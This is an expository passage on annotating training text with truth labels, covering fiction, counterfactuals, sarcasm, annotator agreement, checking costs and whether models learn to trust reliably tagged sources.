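Lewis's second version starts from the shared beliefs of the author's community instead of the real facts. This makes Holmes's solution correct, because Conan Doyle's readers saw no problem with the snake. But it also brings in shared beliefs that are false or repugnant. Badura and Berto's *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (2018) describes an imaginary opponent of the Nazis who writes a novel in Nazi Germany with a Jewish main character. On the second version, it would be true in this novel that the main character is a lesser human being than the Nazi antagonist, which the author didn't intend. In a survey of recent work on Lewis, García-Carpintero argues that a more developed version of the account can withstand the objections.

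An annotator who only labels what a story states can avoid most of this dispute. But a narrator can state something that isn't true even in the story. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of being the best at everything. It is true in the song that Dave is lying.

Stories can also contradict themselves. The Holmes stories place Dr Watson's single war wound sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. Lewis came to prefer counting each location as true in the stories, but not the claim that Watson was wounded in both places. So the usual aggregation rule, that a sentence is true if all its parts are, can fail for fiction.

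### Labels relative to a book

Claims about a novel can nevertheless be easy to label. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people to write pairs of claims about novels they had recently read. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character, and the people who wrote them explained why the false claim was false. For Lena Holt's novel, a pair might be "The engineer sees the bridge walk before the mayor does" and "The mayor sees the bridge walk before the engineer does". The dataset has 1,001 pairs about 67 books. Most of the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

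To check the labels, the researchers hired other people who had read six of the books. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%), far more than the 60.5% agreement between CommonClaim's annotators. This makes sense because the book is the only evidence, and both the labeller and the checker had read all of it. Truth in a story seems to be clear in practice, at least when people choose which claims to write down.

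The label covers one short claim, but the evidence can be much longer. Annotators recorded how much of the book a reader would need in order to check each of 121 pairs:

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% |
| The whole book | 47.9% |

The books averaged about 98,000 words and the claims about 18 words. Labelling a short claim can therefore require a lot of reading, and an annotator who saw only a paragraph of the novel could label very few of these claims.

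GPT-4o, the best model tested, labelled both claims correctly in only 55.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. On average, the stronger models did better when the evidence was a sentence or two (59.8%) than when it was the whole book (41.6%). Current models are probably much better at the task.

Labels like these would suit plot summaries, reviews and essays about novels, as long as each label records the book it refers to. We would still have to decide how to treat the sentences of the novels themselves.

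### Real facts in novels and invented facts elsewhere

"Napoleon invaded Russia" is true both in *War and Peace* and in the real world. Philosophers disagree about whether novelists assert such things. The Stanford article describes Gregory Currie's view that most works of fiction are a patchwork of assertion and fiction-making. John Searle cites the opening lines of *Anna Karenina* as an apparently serious assertion in a novel.

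On the patchwork view, an annotator could label the assertions and leave out the rest, but it would be hard to tell them apart because novelists rarely mark which details they looked up. According to Lewis, an author and readers may share an understanding that what is true in the story matches what the author believes, at least on general questions. Even then, the author may be mistaken or may exploit that understanding to deceive readers.

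Labelling every sentence by whether it is true of the real world would avoid this guesswork, but it would give good fiction the same label as misinformation. Suppose Holt's novel contains the lines "The bridge opened in 1932. That night it walked across the river." The first sentence would get a "true" control token and the second a "false" one. A model that always wrote after the "true" token would have learned from only the historical parts of novels.

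A simpler option is to label the whole novel "neither" and to label separately any part where the author is plainly informing the reader, such as a historical note at the end. The real facts in the story would then not be labelled true, but most of them are probably in other sources too.

The annotator then has to know that the document is a novel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no feature of style or syntax reliably separates fiction from non-fiction, because writers of either can imitate the other. Most philosophers look instead at what the author intended readers to do with the text. The evidence for that intention is usually outside the text, in how the author published it.

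This also works for inventions in supposedly factual writing. In 1980 *The Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", an article by Janet Cooke, much of which was made up. Cooke meant readers to believe it, so its invented claims should be labelled "false". The *Histories* of the Roman historian Tacitus are harder to label. They contain made-up battle scenes, but readers at the time accepted such embellishment in works of history.

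The evidence that a text is fiction belongs to the whole document, so it can get lost when software splits the document up. The method by Tan and colleagues evaluates chunks of 128 tokens. Its judge is supposed to allow unusual but plausible story events, but it can do so only if the earlier text makes clear that the chunk is part of a story. Dataset builders should therefore copy the document's "fiction" mark to every piece.

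### If-sentences and their parts

Most hypotheticals are easier to recognise. "If the bridge had been built of wood, the fire of 1950 would have destroyed it" is a counterfactual, a sentence about what would have happened if things had been different. If the Arden bridge is actually made of steel and survived the fire, "the bridge was built of wood" and "the fire destroyed the bridge" are both false, but the whole sentence may well be true.

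The logical rule that treats "if A then B" as "B, or not A" doesn't help here. The bridge isn't wooden, so "not A" is true, and the rule makes the sentence true whatever B is. It also makes "If the bridge had been built of wood, the fire of 1950 would have left it unharmed" true.

The standard account uses possible worlds again. In fact, as Badura and Berto explain, Lewis's first account of fiction builds on it. Put simply:

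"If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than every world where A is true and C is not.

In the bridge example, the closest worlds are those where the bridge is made of timber and everything else, including the fire, is as similar to ours as possible. If the fire was large, the timber bridge burns down in those worlds, so the sentence is true. The bridge survives only in worlds further from ours, such as one where a thunderstorm puts the fire out. But if the fire was only a burning litter bin, the timber bridge probably survives in the closest worlds, and the sentence is false.

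So the label depends partly on ordinary facts, such as the size of the fire and how quickly timber burns, and partly on which worlds count as close, which can be a matter of opinion. If engineers had chosen wood in 1932, they might have added fire protection, and it isn't obvious whether the closest worlds include it. Many counterfactuals will therefore need the label "unknown".

The sentence also presupposes that there was a fire in 1950, which an annotator can write out as a claim and check. The clauses "the bridge had been built of wood" and "the fire would have destroyed it" shouldn't get their own labels, because the author asserts neither. If splitting software extracted "The fire of 1950 destroyed the Arden bridge", it would be correct to label that claim false, but the label would record an error that the author didn't make.

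A supposition can also extend over several sentences. A classic proof that there are infinitely many primes begins, "Suppose that there are only finitely many primes." In the next few sentences, the writer multiplies these primes together, adds one, and derives a contradiction. The supposition is false, and so are some of the steps that depend on it, but the proof is correct. Labelling it sentence by sentence would mark parts of a correct proof as false, so the annotator needs to see the whole proof.

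### The CommitmentBank

Some clauses inside an if-sentence or a question do commit the author. Compare two remarks:

- "If the mayor knows that the bridge is unsafe, the council should ask why it is open."
- "If the mayor thinks that the bridge is unsafe, the council should ask why it is open."

As in a negative sentence, "knows" still suggests that the author considers the bridge unsafe, while "thinks" leaves this open. Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser used the CommitmentBank, a dataset they published in 2019, to test how readers interpret such verbs.

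The CommitmentBank contains 1,200 short extracts from newspapers, fiction and conversation. The last sentence of each extract has a clause after a verb such as "know", "think" or "say", and both the verb and the clause are inside a negation, a question, an if-clause or the scope of a word like "might". Writers normally don't assert what they put in these settings. Several readers rate how certain the author or speaker is that the clause is true, from −3 (certain that it is false) to 3 (certain that it is true).

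Verbs like "know" tend to get higher ratings, but ratings vary a lot between verbs and between extracts with the same verb. So an annotator can't rely on a list of verbs alone, and should read at least the sentences before the one being labelled.

As with FactBank, the ratings measure commitment rather than truth. They could help a truth-labelling project decide which embedded clauses to check. The author is responsible for a clause with an average near 3, so somebody should check it. An average near 0 could mean that every reader chose 0, or that half chose 3 and half chose −3, so it would help to keep the individual ratings.

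### Sarcasm

A sarcastic remark can be literally false but true as its author meant it. In one tweet from the *iSarcasm* dataset (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), the writer calls an event a big conspiracy and adds that people have been faking the moon landings for years. The writer explained that they were making fun of conspiracy theorists, and gave a non-sarcastic version in which the landings really happened.

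Neither truth value works well as a label on the words of this tweet. Labelling them "false" would treat the author as a conspiracy theorist. Labelling them "true" would be worse, because training with control tokens would then put the "true" token in front of a statement that the moon landings were faked. It would be better to label what the author meant, "The moon landings happened", as a separate claim and mark it as intended but not stated.

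Annotators can't just reverse the literal label either. A linguist who sorted the dataset's 777 sarcastic tweets found 12 understatements, 64 overstatements and 50 rhetorical questions among them. One understatement was about somebody who had cashed out a bet early for five thousand instead of winning 295 thousand. The tweet said the person had still made five thousand, which is literally true. A rhetorical question has no literal truth value to reverse.

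#### What authors meant and what readers guessed

To build the dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. For the sarcastic one, the users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the tweet without it. Three other people then labelled each tweet in the test set, and the majority decided. All the readers shared the same gender and country, to reduce cultural differences. For the 459 tweets compared, the results were:

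| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They agreed with the writers on 83% of tweets overall, only slightly more than the 81% they would have reached by calling every tweet sincere. The readers didn't agree much with each other either, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39.

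The false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary text, where sarcasm is rarer. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) cites earlier estimates of 8 to 12%. If 100 of 1,000 remarks were sarcastic and readers made errors at the rates in the table, they would find 70 of the sarcastic remarks and wrongly flag about 121 of the 900 sincere ones. Nearly two-thirds of the remarks labelled sarcastic would be sincere.

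Hashtags such as #sarcasm are an easy but imperfect way to get the author's view. None of the tweets that users submitted had such a hashtag. When annotators saw tweets from an older dataset with the hashtags removed, they labelled 58% of the previously tagged ones as not sarcastic. Some of those authors may have been writing *about* sarcasm, and others may have added the tag because the words alone didn't make the sarcasm clear.

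#### How much context helps

Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) found in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* that annotators frequently needed context to judge whether a writer was being ironic. In an example from Jang and Frassinelli, a speaker who has no plants gets a watering can from a friend and replies, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The reply is hard to interpret without that context.

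Jang and Frassinelli collected 7,040 replies to imagined situations. The writers rated their own sarcasm from 1 to 6, and other people rated the same replies after seeing the situation. Even with this context, agreement among these raters was only moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.46 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Agreement between annotators varies widely in other datasets. Two annotators labelled scenes from television comedies with access to the preceding dialogue and the video, but kappa was only 0.23 for most of the scenes. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in the Yorùbá language, all three annotators agreed on 83% of items, though a raw percentage isn't directly comparable with a kappa. The researchers credit good guidelines and the annotators' shared cultural knowledge.

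Jang and Frassinelli also found that models consistently predicted sarcasm better when trained on other people's labels than on the writers' own. Better prediction doesn't show that the readers were right about what the writers meant. Readers have to judge from the text and the situation, so they probably base their labels on clues that are also available to a model, while a writer may have a private joke in mind.

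Software could do some of this labelling, though probably not much better than people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 67.5% against human labels of television dialogue. Newer models may do better, but they can't use clues that the text doesn't contain.

### "Neither" or no label at all

A project could mark unasserted text as "neither" or leave it unlabelled. In Trott's scheme, unlabelled text counts as unknown, so a novel would be in the same category as an unchecked web page. A "neither" label records that somebody checked the text and found no assertion in it.

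*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives some support to the case for a third label. It looked inside 16 open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, for signs of three categories based on what a model has learned. A statement is true for the model if its knowledge supports the statement strongly enough, false if its knowledge supports the negation strongly enough, and neither true nor false otherwise.

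The researchers trained a separate probe for each category and combined them into a three-way probe, which clearly outperformed probes built only for true and false. The two-way probes could abstain when their result was unclear, but they often classified "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. The internal signals for true and false also weren't exact opposites. These results suggest that a model can represent a third category, so training with three labels should at least be possible.

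But the "neither" statements in the study were very different from fiction. They were about things the researchers had made up, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers removed any that matched existing places or words. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses such statements, treats them as intentionally unfamiliar claims. A model that reacts to them differently may just be detecting that it has never seen the names. For truth labels, such unfamiliarity is closer to "unknown" than to "not asserted".

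*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) includes statements from well-known fiction, such as one that places the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. It labels these "neither" even when they are true in the story, partly because confusing truth in a story with truth in the real world could be dangerous with medical claims.

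In one of their tests, they put 100 fictional or made-up statements into a model's prompt as things to believe, and then asked whether various real facts were true, false or neither. They measured

(real facts that the model accepted before but not afterwards) / (real facts that it accepted before)

Across 21 models, the made-up statements generally did more damage than the fictional ones, and this share was often above one half. So models respond differently to familiar fiction and to unfamiliar names, and a single "neither" label for both would hide that difference. The result may mean that a few novels labelled "true" by mistake would do limited harm, but the experiment changed prompts and probes and did not train the models on such labels.

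A "neither" label is useful when training with control tokens, because a developer could then use the "true" token for factual questions and the "neither" token when a user asks for a story. If novels had no token, the model would learn to associate them with all the other unlabelled text. With loss masking, it matters little whether a novel is labelled "neither" or left unlabelled, because the program would normally train on the whole novel in both cases.

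The label "neither" is a good choice when the annotator can be confident, as with a published novel or a clear supposition. It is riskier for sarcasm. When readers of the tweets saw sarcasm, they were wrong 45% of the time, and a sincere conspiracy theory mistaken for sarcasm would be labelled "neither" instead of "false". When an annotator only suspects sarcasm, it seems better to leave the remark unlabelled.

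### Labelling the rest of the Arden passage

The last three sentences of the Arden passage are "That was a brilliant forecast", the counterfactual about the fire, and the sentence about Holt's novel. They could get these labels:

| Words in the passage | Standalone claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "That was a brilliant forecast" | None | No label |
| Possibly meant by those words | The mayor's forecast was wrong. | True if the ten years are over, otherwise unknown |
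| The whole if-sentence | If the Arden bridge had been built of wood, the fire of 1950 would have destroyed it. | Unknown |
| "the fire of 1950" | There was a fire at the Arden bridge in 1950. | Unknown until somebody checks |
| The whole sentence about the novel | In Lena Holt's novel, the Arden bridge walks across the river at night. | True |

"That was a brilliant forecast" is probably sarcastic if the author wrote it after the ten years were over, because the bridge is still standing. If the author wrote it the day after the mayor spoke, it could be sincere praise. The passage has no date, so the annotator should leave the words unlabelled and add the intended claim only if they find one. Even if the praise were sincere, it would be an opinion and be labelled "neither".

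The if-sentence stays "unknown" until the annotator finds out how large the fire was. A newspaper from 1950 might show whether there was a fire and, if so, how large it was.

The sentence about the novel is the easiest to label. It makes an ordinary claim about a book, and the claim is true because we assumed that the book contains the scene. The annotator only has to keep the words "In Lena Holt's novel" attached, because without them the sentence would be a false claim about a bridge.

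## Cost, agreement and choosing a unit

The five sentences of the Arden passage needed nine labelling decisions. A training dataset contains millions of passages, so a project also has to consider what each label costs and whether a second annotator would choose the same one.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who mark nearly everything true will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

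κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for chance agreement among three or more annotators.

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 claims. Each marks 50 of them false, and 30 of these are the same claims. They agree on those 30 and on 930 true ones, or 96% of all the claims. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. So kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. That seems reasonable, because when one annotator marks a claim false, the other agrees only 60% of the time.

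Two annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, which is a raw agreement of 90.3%. Chance alone would have produced agreement of only about 50%, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.81. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports high raw agreement but low corrected agreement for several rare labels. False claims are fairly rare in most text, so a project that labels them should expect the same pattern.

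The unit also affects raw agreement. Suppose the 1,000 claims come in paragraphs of ten, and each annotator labels a paragraph "false" if they marked any claim in it false. If the false labels fall at random, the same two annotators would agree on only 77% of paragraphs. But kappa would be 0.52, not much below the 0.58 for claims. Most of the drop in raw agreement happens because "false" is a more common label for paragraphs than for claims.

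For graded scales like PolitiFact's, Krippendorff's alpha is often more suitable:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, "True" against "Mostly True" counts as a smaller disagreement than "True" against "False". *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable and one of at least 0.667 is good enough for tentative conclusions.

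### Agreement on larger and smaller units

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two units on the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. Others judged every clause as supported or unsupported, and the researchers averaged these judgements to score the summary. Three people did each task. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of annotators' scores for a summary averaged 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause judgements.

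This favours small units, though less strongly than it first appears. An average of many judgements varies less than a single rating, even if the individual judgements are no more reliable. A dataset with claim labels would store the individual judgements, and for those Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 on the stories and 0.53 on the biomedical articles. (For comparison, professional fact-checkers rating whole news articles reached 0.38.)

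*RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of language models' answers with their errors marked, reports the opposite result. Its two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans, the exact words that were wrong. The results probably differ because Krishna and colleagues divided the summaries into clauses before anyone judged them, while the RAGTruth annotators had to find each error and decide where it began and ended.

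Such boundaries cause a lot of disagreement. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), team members marked the errors in a public dataset by hand. They measured overlap with the official answers as the text that both sets of spans cover, divided by the text that either covers. Their average overlap was 0.43, and the best annotator reached 0.48, below the 0.57 of the team's best automated system. The team suspected that its members had used different evidence and guidelines from the official annotators.

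Some boundary disagreements hardly matter. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared 6,280 pairs of annotations that marked different words in the same text, and in 22.3% of them one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. In the Arden passage, one annotator might mark "400" and another "400 metres long", and both would have found the same error. Belikova and Rykov also warn against comparing scores for different units, since each score depends on how the researchers split the text, drew boundaries and combined the labels.

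Large units don't guarantee agreement either. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), three annotators marked the smallest spans that needed changing. Their agreement on whether a response contained any error was only 0.39 to 0.55 (Fleiss' kappa).

Good evidence may matter more to agreement than the unit does. The two annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappas ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error and 0.80 for the detailed type of error, and the overlap between spans was 0.83. The *HalluTruthQA-4K* reviewers were checking records that experts had already labelled, which probably made agreement easier.

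Clearer instructions would remove only some of the remaining disagreement. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of atomic facts, depending on which system wrote the text. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases, such as whether someone who produced one music video is "a producer". Another 21% were plain mistakes.

### What checking costs

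Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4 to annotate. With 26 to 41 facts per biography, that is 10 to 15 cents per fact. Krishna and colleagues paid $15 to $20 an hour, and their annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause without highlighted hints, which comes to 17 to 23 cents per clause. The first five clauses of each summary took a median of 116 seconds because annotators were still getting to know the source. Labelling every claim in one document is therefore cheaper per claim than labelling claims scattered across many documents.

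Cheaper workers may not save money. Krishna and colleagues used a recruitment test on which guessing would score about 50%. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 62%, and freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

Automated checking was already much cheaper in 2024, when Jerry Wei and colleagues put SAFE's cost at about $0.19 per biography, or roughly half a cent per fact. *FactAlign* (2024) cut costs further by replacing SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches. Its counts still correlated with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reported costs of about $1 per 100 claims for its own system and $3 for GPT-4o with web search.

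If the project already has the evidence, checking costs much less. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev on 495 claims, each paired with a source document. Jev is a "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The paper also tested a cascade, which accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the other claims to GPT-6 Astra.

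| Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.048 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Cascade | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, but Jev lets through far more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra. The cascade costs two-thirds less than the larger model, although sending a similar share of claims to the larger model at random worked just as well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a similar cascade on a broader set of judging tasks, where it was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. A project should probably test on its own data whether the cheap model's confidence helps to choose which claims to send on.

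Splitting text into premises can make a cheap checker usable. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It measured how often a system scored a correct comment above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. On whole comments about language-processing papers, Jev scored 49.9%. Its score rose to 63.0% when GPT-5.5 first rewrote each comment as separate premises, without reading the paper, and Jev then checked those premises. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% by reading the paper and judging the whole comment, which cost about twice as much, though neither score is good.

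The highest published accuracy on the benchmark that Do Rosario and Atef drew their claims from is about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reached it on 29,320 claims with a system that combines three models and is sold by the company they founded. The best single model is about as accurate. On average across the benchmark's eleven datasets, the system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones.

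### A budget for one million paragraphs

Suppose a dataset has one million paragraphs, each with five sentences and ten claims. It needs one million paragraph labels, five million sentence labels or ten million claim labels. We again assume that 5% of claims are false and that errors are independent. Human checking costs 12 cents per claim, about the average for Min and colleagues, and the checker stops checking a unit after finding one false claim. Software checks each unit once.

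| Checker | Cost per 1,000 checks | Paragraphs | Sentences | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $120 | $960,000 | $1,170,000 | $1,200,000 |
| GPT-4o with web search | $30 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, evidence supplied | $8.93 | $8,930 | $44,650 | $89,300 |
| Cascade, evidence supplied | $2.92 | $2,920 | $14,600 | $29,200 |
| Jev, evidence supplied | $0.048 | $48 | $240 | $480 |

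With human annotators, labeling each claim costs only 25% more than labeling whole paragraphs and produces ten times as many labels. The difference in cost is small because annotators labeling a paragraph still check about eight claims on average, even with early stopping.

When software does the checking, the cost rises in proportion to the number of units. The figures for paragraphs and sentences are probably too low, because the prices come from checks on single claims, and a paragraph with ten claims may need several searches and much more evidence. The table also leaves out the cost of splitting the text. Finding evidence is probably the largest automated expense, since a check costs far less when the model already has the evidence than when it uses web search.

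#### How many labels would be wrong

The low prices are less attractive once we count the errors. If a checker had Hobbs and Hinson's average rates, it would sort the ten million claims like this:

| | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 million true claims | 7.78 million | 1.72 million |
| 0.5 million false claims | 0.11 million | 0.39 million |

About 98.6% of the "true" labels would be correct, but only 18% of the "false" ones would be. True claims are so common that even a modest error rate on them produces more incorrect "false" labels than correct ones. On RAGTruth, one of the benchmark's datasets, the system accepted 84.9% of supported claims and rejected 90.8% of unsupported ones. Even at those rates, only 24% of the "false" labels would be correct.

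These rates may not apply to ordinary web text. The benchmark tests whether one document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. But if a project trained a model directly on such "false" labels, most of the text labeled false would be accurate.

#### What a first pass and sampling save

A better plan is to have software check every claim and people check only the ones it marks false. In this example, people would check 2.1 million claims for about $253,000. If the software cost as much as GPT-6 Astra, the total would be about $342,000, compared with $1.2 million for human checking alone. If the people made no mistakes, every "false" label would be correct. About 1.2% of the "true" labels would still be wrong, which is about 114,000 claims.

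Those remaining errors would not be random, because they are the falsehoods that are hard for software to detect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that training label errors that depended on the content of the example, unlike random ones, significantly harmed programs that detect false statements.

A first pass can also pick out claims that need no further checking. In 20% of cases in Hobbs and Hinson's test, two inexpensive models were both confident that the claim was supported, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases. This saves less, because the other 80% still needed a third model.

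Labeling only a sample of the paragraphs saves the most money. Trott expected that labeling some fraction like a tenth would be enough to teach the model. If a tenth is enough, the combined plan costs about $34,000. The project should choose whole paragraphs at random and label every claim in them. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of each summary's clauses gave much the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them. That works for scoring summaries, but in a training dataset it would leave half the clauses unlabeled.

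### Facts that change

"The Arden bridge is closed" may be true in June and false in September. Belikova and Rykov handle this by defining factuality as consistency with what is known about the world at a particular time. A truth label therefore needs at least two dates, the time the claim is about and the date of the evidence.

The simplest method is to put the first date into the standalone claim. "The Arden bridge was closed on 10 June 2026" stays true after the bridge reopens, so its label stays correct. Without the date, two accurate web pages could seem to contradict each other, and the model would be trained on the same words labelled both true and false.

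Some old text was true when its author wrote it but would be false today. If the Arden bridge was the longest in the county until 1990, a 1950 guidebook that calls it the longest should have the label "true". Labelling it by today's facts would treat a careful author as mistaken. However, a model that sees the "true" label without the date could learn that the bridge is still the longest, so the training text should include the date.

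The date of the evidence matters even for claims about the past, because better evidence may appear. Min and colleagues ran their automated checks against a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, so anyone can repeat them with the same text. The choice of source matters too. When they searched the wider web for 30 facts that Wikipedia didn't support, all about little-known people, they found support for three.

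A project can save money by rechecking only the labels that might expire. The label on "Opened in 1932" needs no regular review, but a prediction such as the mayor's needs to be checked on the day it falls due. For claims about current office-holders, prices or records, the annotator could set a review date, though they would have to guess how long to wait.

### A procedure for labelling text

These steps combine the evidence on labelling with some judgement about what is practical.

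1. *Identify the kind of text.* The annotator looks at the whole document and its source to see whether it is a novel, a news report or something else, and software copies this mark to every piece. The case for this step rests mainly on argument, since the clues to fiction often lie outside the passage.

2. *Attribute reported speech.* The annotator records who asserts each claim and labels the report separately from what it reports. FactBank's kappa of 0.81 for how certain each source is suggests that people can do this fairly reliably. Checking the report before the reported claim is a matter of judgement.

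3. *Choose the unit.* The project first rules out any unit that its training method can't use. It then checks every claim in a few hundred paragraphs to see how many are mixed. How much mixing to accept is a judgement about cost.

4. *Split where the parts differ in truth.* Annotators should all receive the same pieces, because the results from LongEval and RAGTruth suggest that people agree less when they also have to find the boundaries. Software may need to split everything in order to check it. Afterwards, the project can merge neighbouring pieces that have the same label. In the budget example, one label for each wholly true paragraph, one for each wholly true sentence elsewhere, and claim labels only inside mixed sentences would reduce ten million labels to about 3.1 million without losing information. The merging rule is a practical choice that these studies didn't test.

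5. *Allow "unknown" and "neither".* The debatable cases that Min and colleagues found, and the many kinds of sentence that CommonClaim's annotators marked "neither", are good evidence that two labels are too few. Where to draw the line between "unknown" and "neither" is partly a matter of judgement.

6. *Record the evidence and the dates.* The high agreement in Halluscoring 2026 suggests that shared evidence helps annotators, although no comparison group worked without it. The record also lets somebody else repeat the check. The review dates are guesswork.

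7. *Audit a sample.* The project draws 500 "true" and 500 "false" labels from different documents and has two people check each claim independently. At 12 cents per check, this costs $240. If 95% of one group's labels are correct, the sample will usually show this to within about two percentage points. Sampling the two labels separately matters because a simple random sample would contain few "false" ones.

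People should do the audit, even if software did most of the labelling. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three model judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Another model might therefore approve wrong labels. The auditors should also count errors separately for each kind of text. If most of the wrong labels come from old guidebooks, for example, the project can recheck those labels or change them to "unknown".

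## Checking whether models learn from the labels

Even accurate truth labels would be useless if the model didn't learn from them. The experiments on conditional training showed that a model can learn to write different text after a "good" token. Truth labels may require the model to learn something harder. When someone asks it how long the Arden bridge is, it should rely more on the training text marked true than on the text marked false, although it has learned to predict both.

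### Tags that mark a reliable source

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested something very close to this with meaningless tags. They gave famous people random aliases, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". Each definition combined a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate questions used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Each tag was a random string of six characters, so the model couldn't know its meaning from earlier training.

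The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and questions with answers. One tag always came before correct definitions, and the other always came before wrong ones. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described somebody who lived in the UK.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them.

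The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. If the model had learned nothing about the tags, it would have done equally well with both.

The experiment used a version of the open model Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, 4,000 famous people and six questions about each. Over 20 runs, the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the question asked only for the name behind the alias. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when it answered questions.

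The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, without any special training method. Several of their variations bear on truth labels:

- *Accuracy of the tag.* When a tag was right only half the time, the model paid no attention to it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag. A label that is usually right can therefore outweigh other evidence in the training text, even where the label is wrong.
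- *Position.* The effect was clear only when the name came last. With the tag after the name, it disappeared on the direct questions about names and was weaker on the others. This favours putting a truth label before the text, as Trott proposed.
- *Model size.* Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because larger models know more about the people.
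- *Batch size.* The effect weakened when the program processed more examples before each update. With almost all the data in one batch it vanished, but the model also got worse at everything else.

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions about names, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model learned to trust the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain it. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected. A labelling project should therefore compare text marked "true" with unlabelled text as well as with text marked "false". Otherwise, distrust of the "false" label could look like trust in the "true" label.

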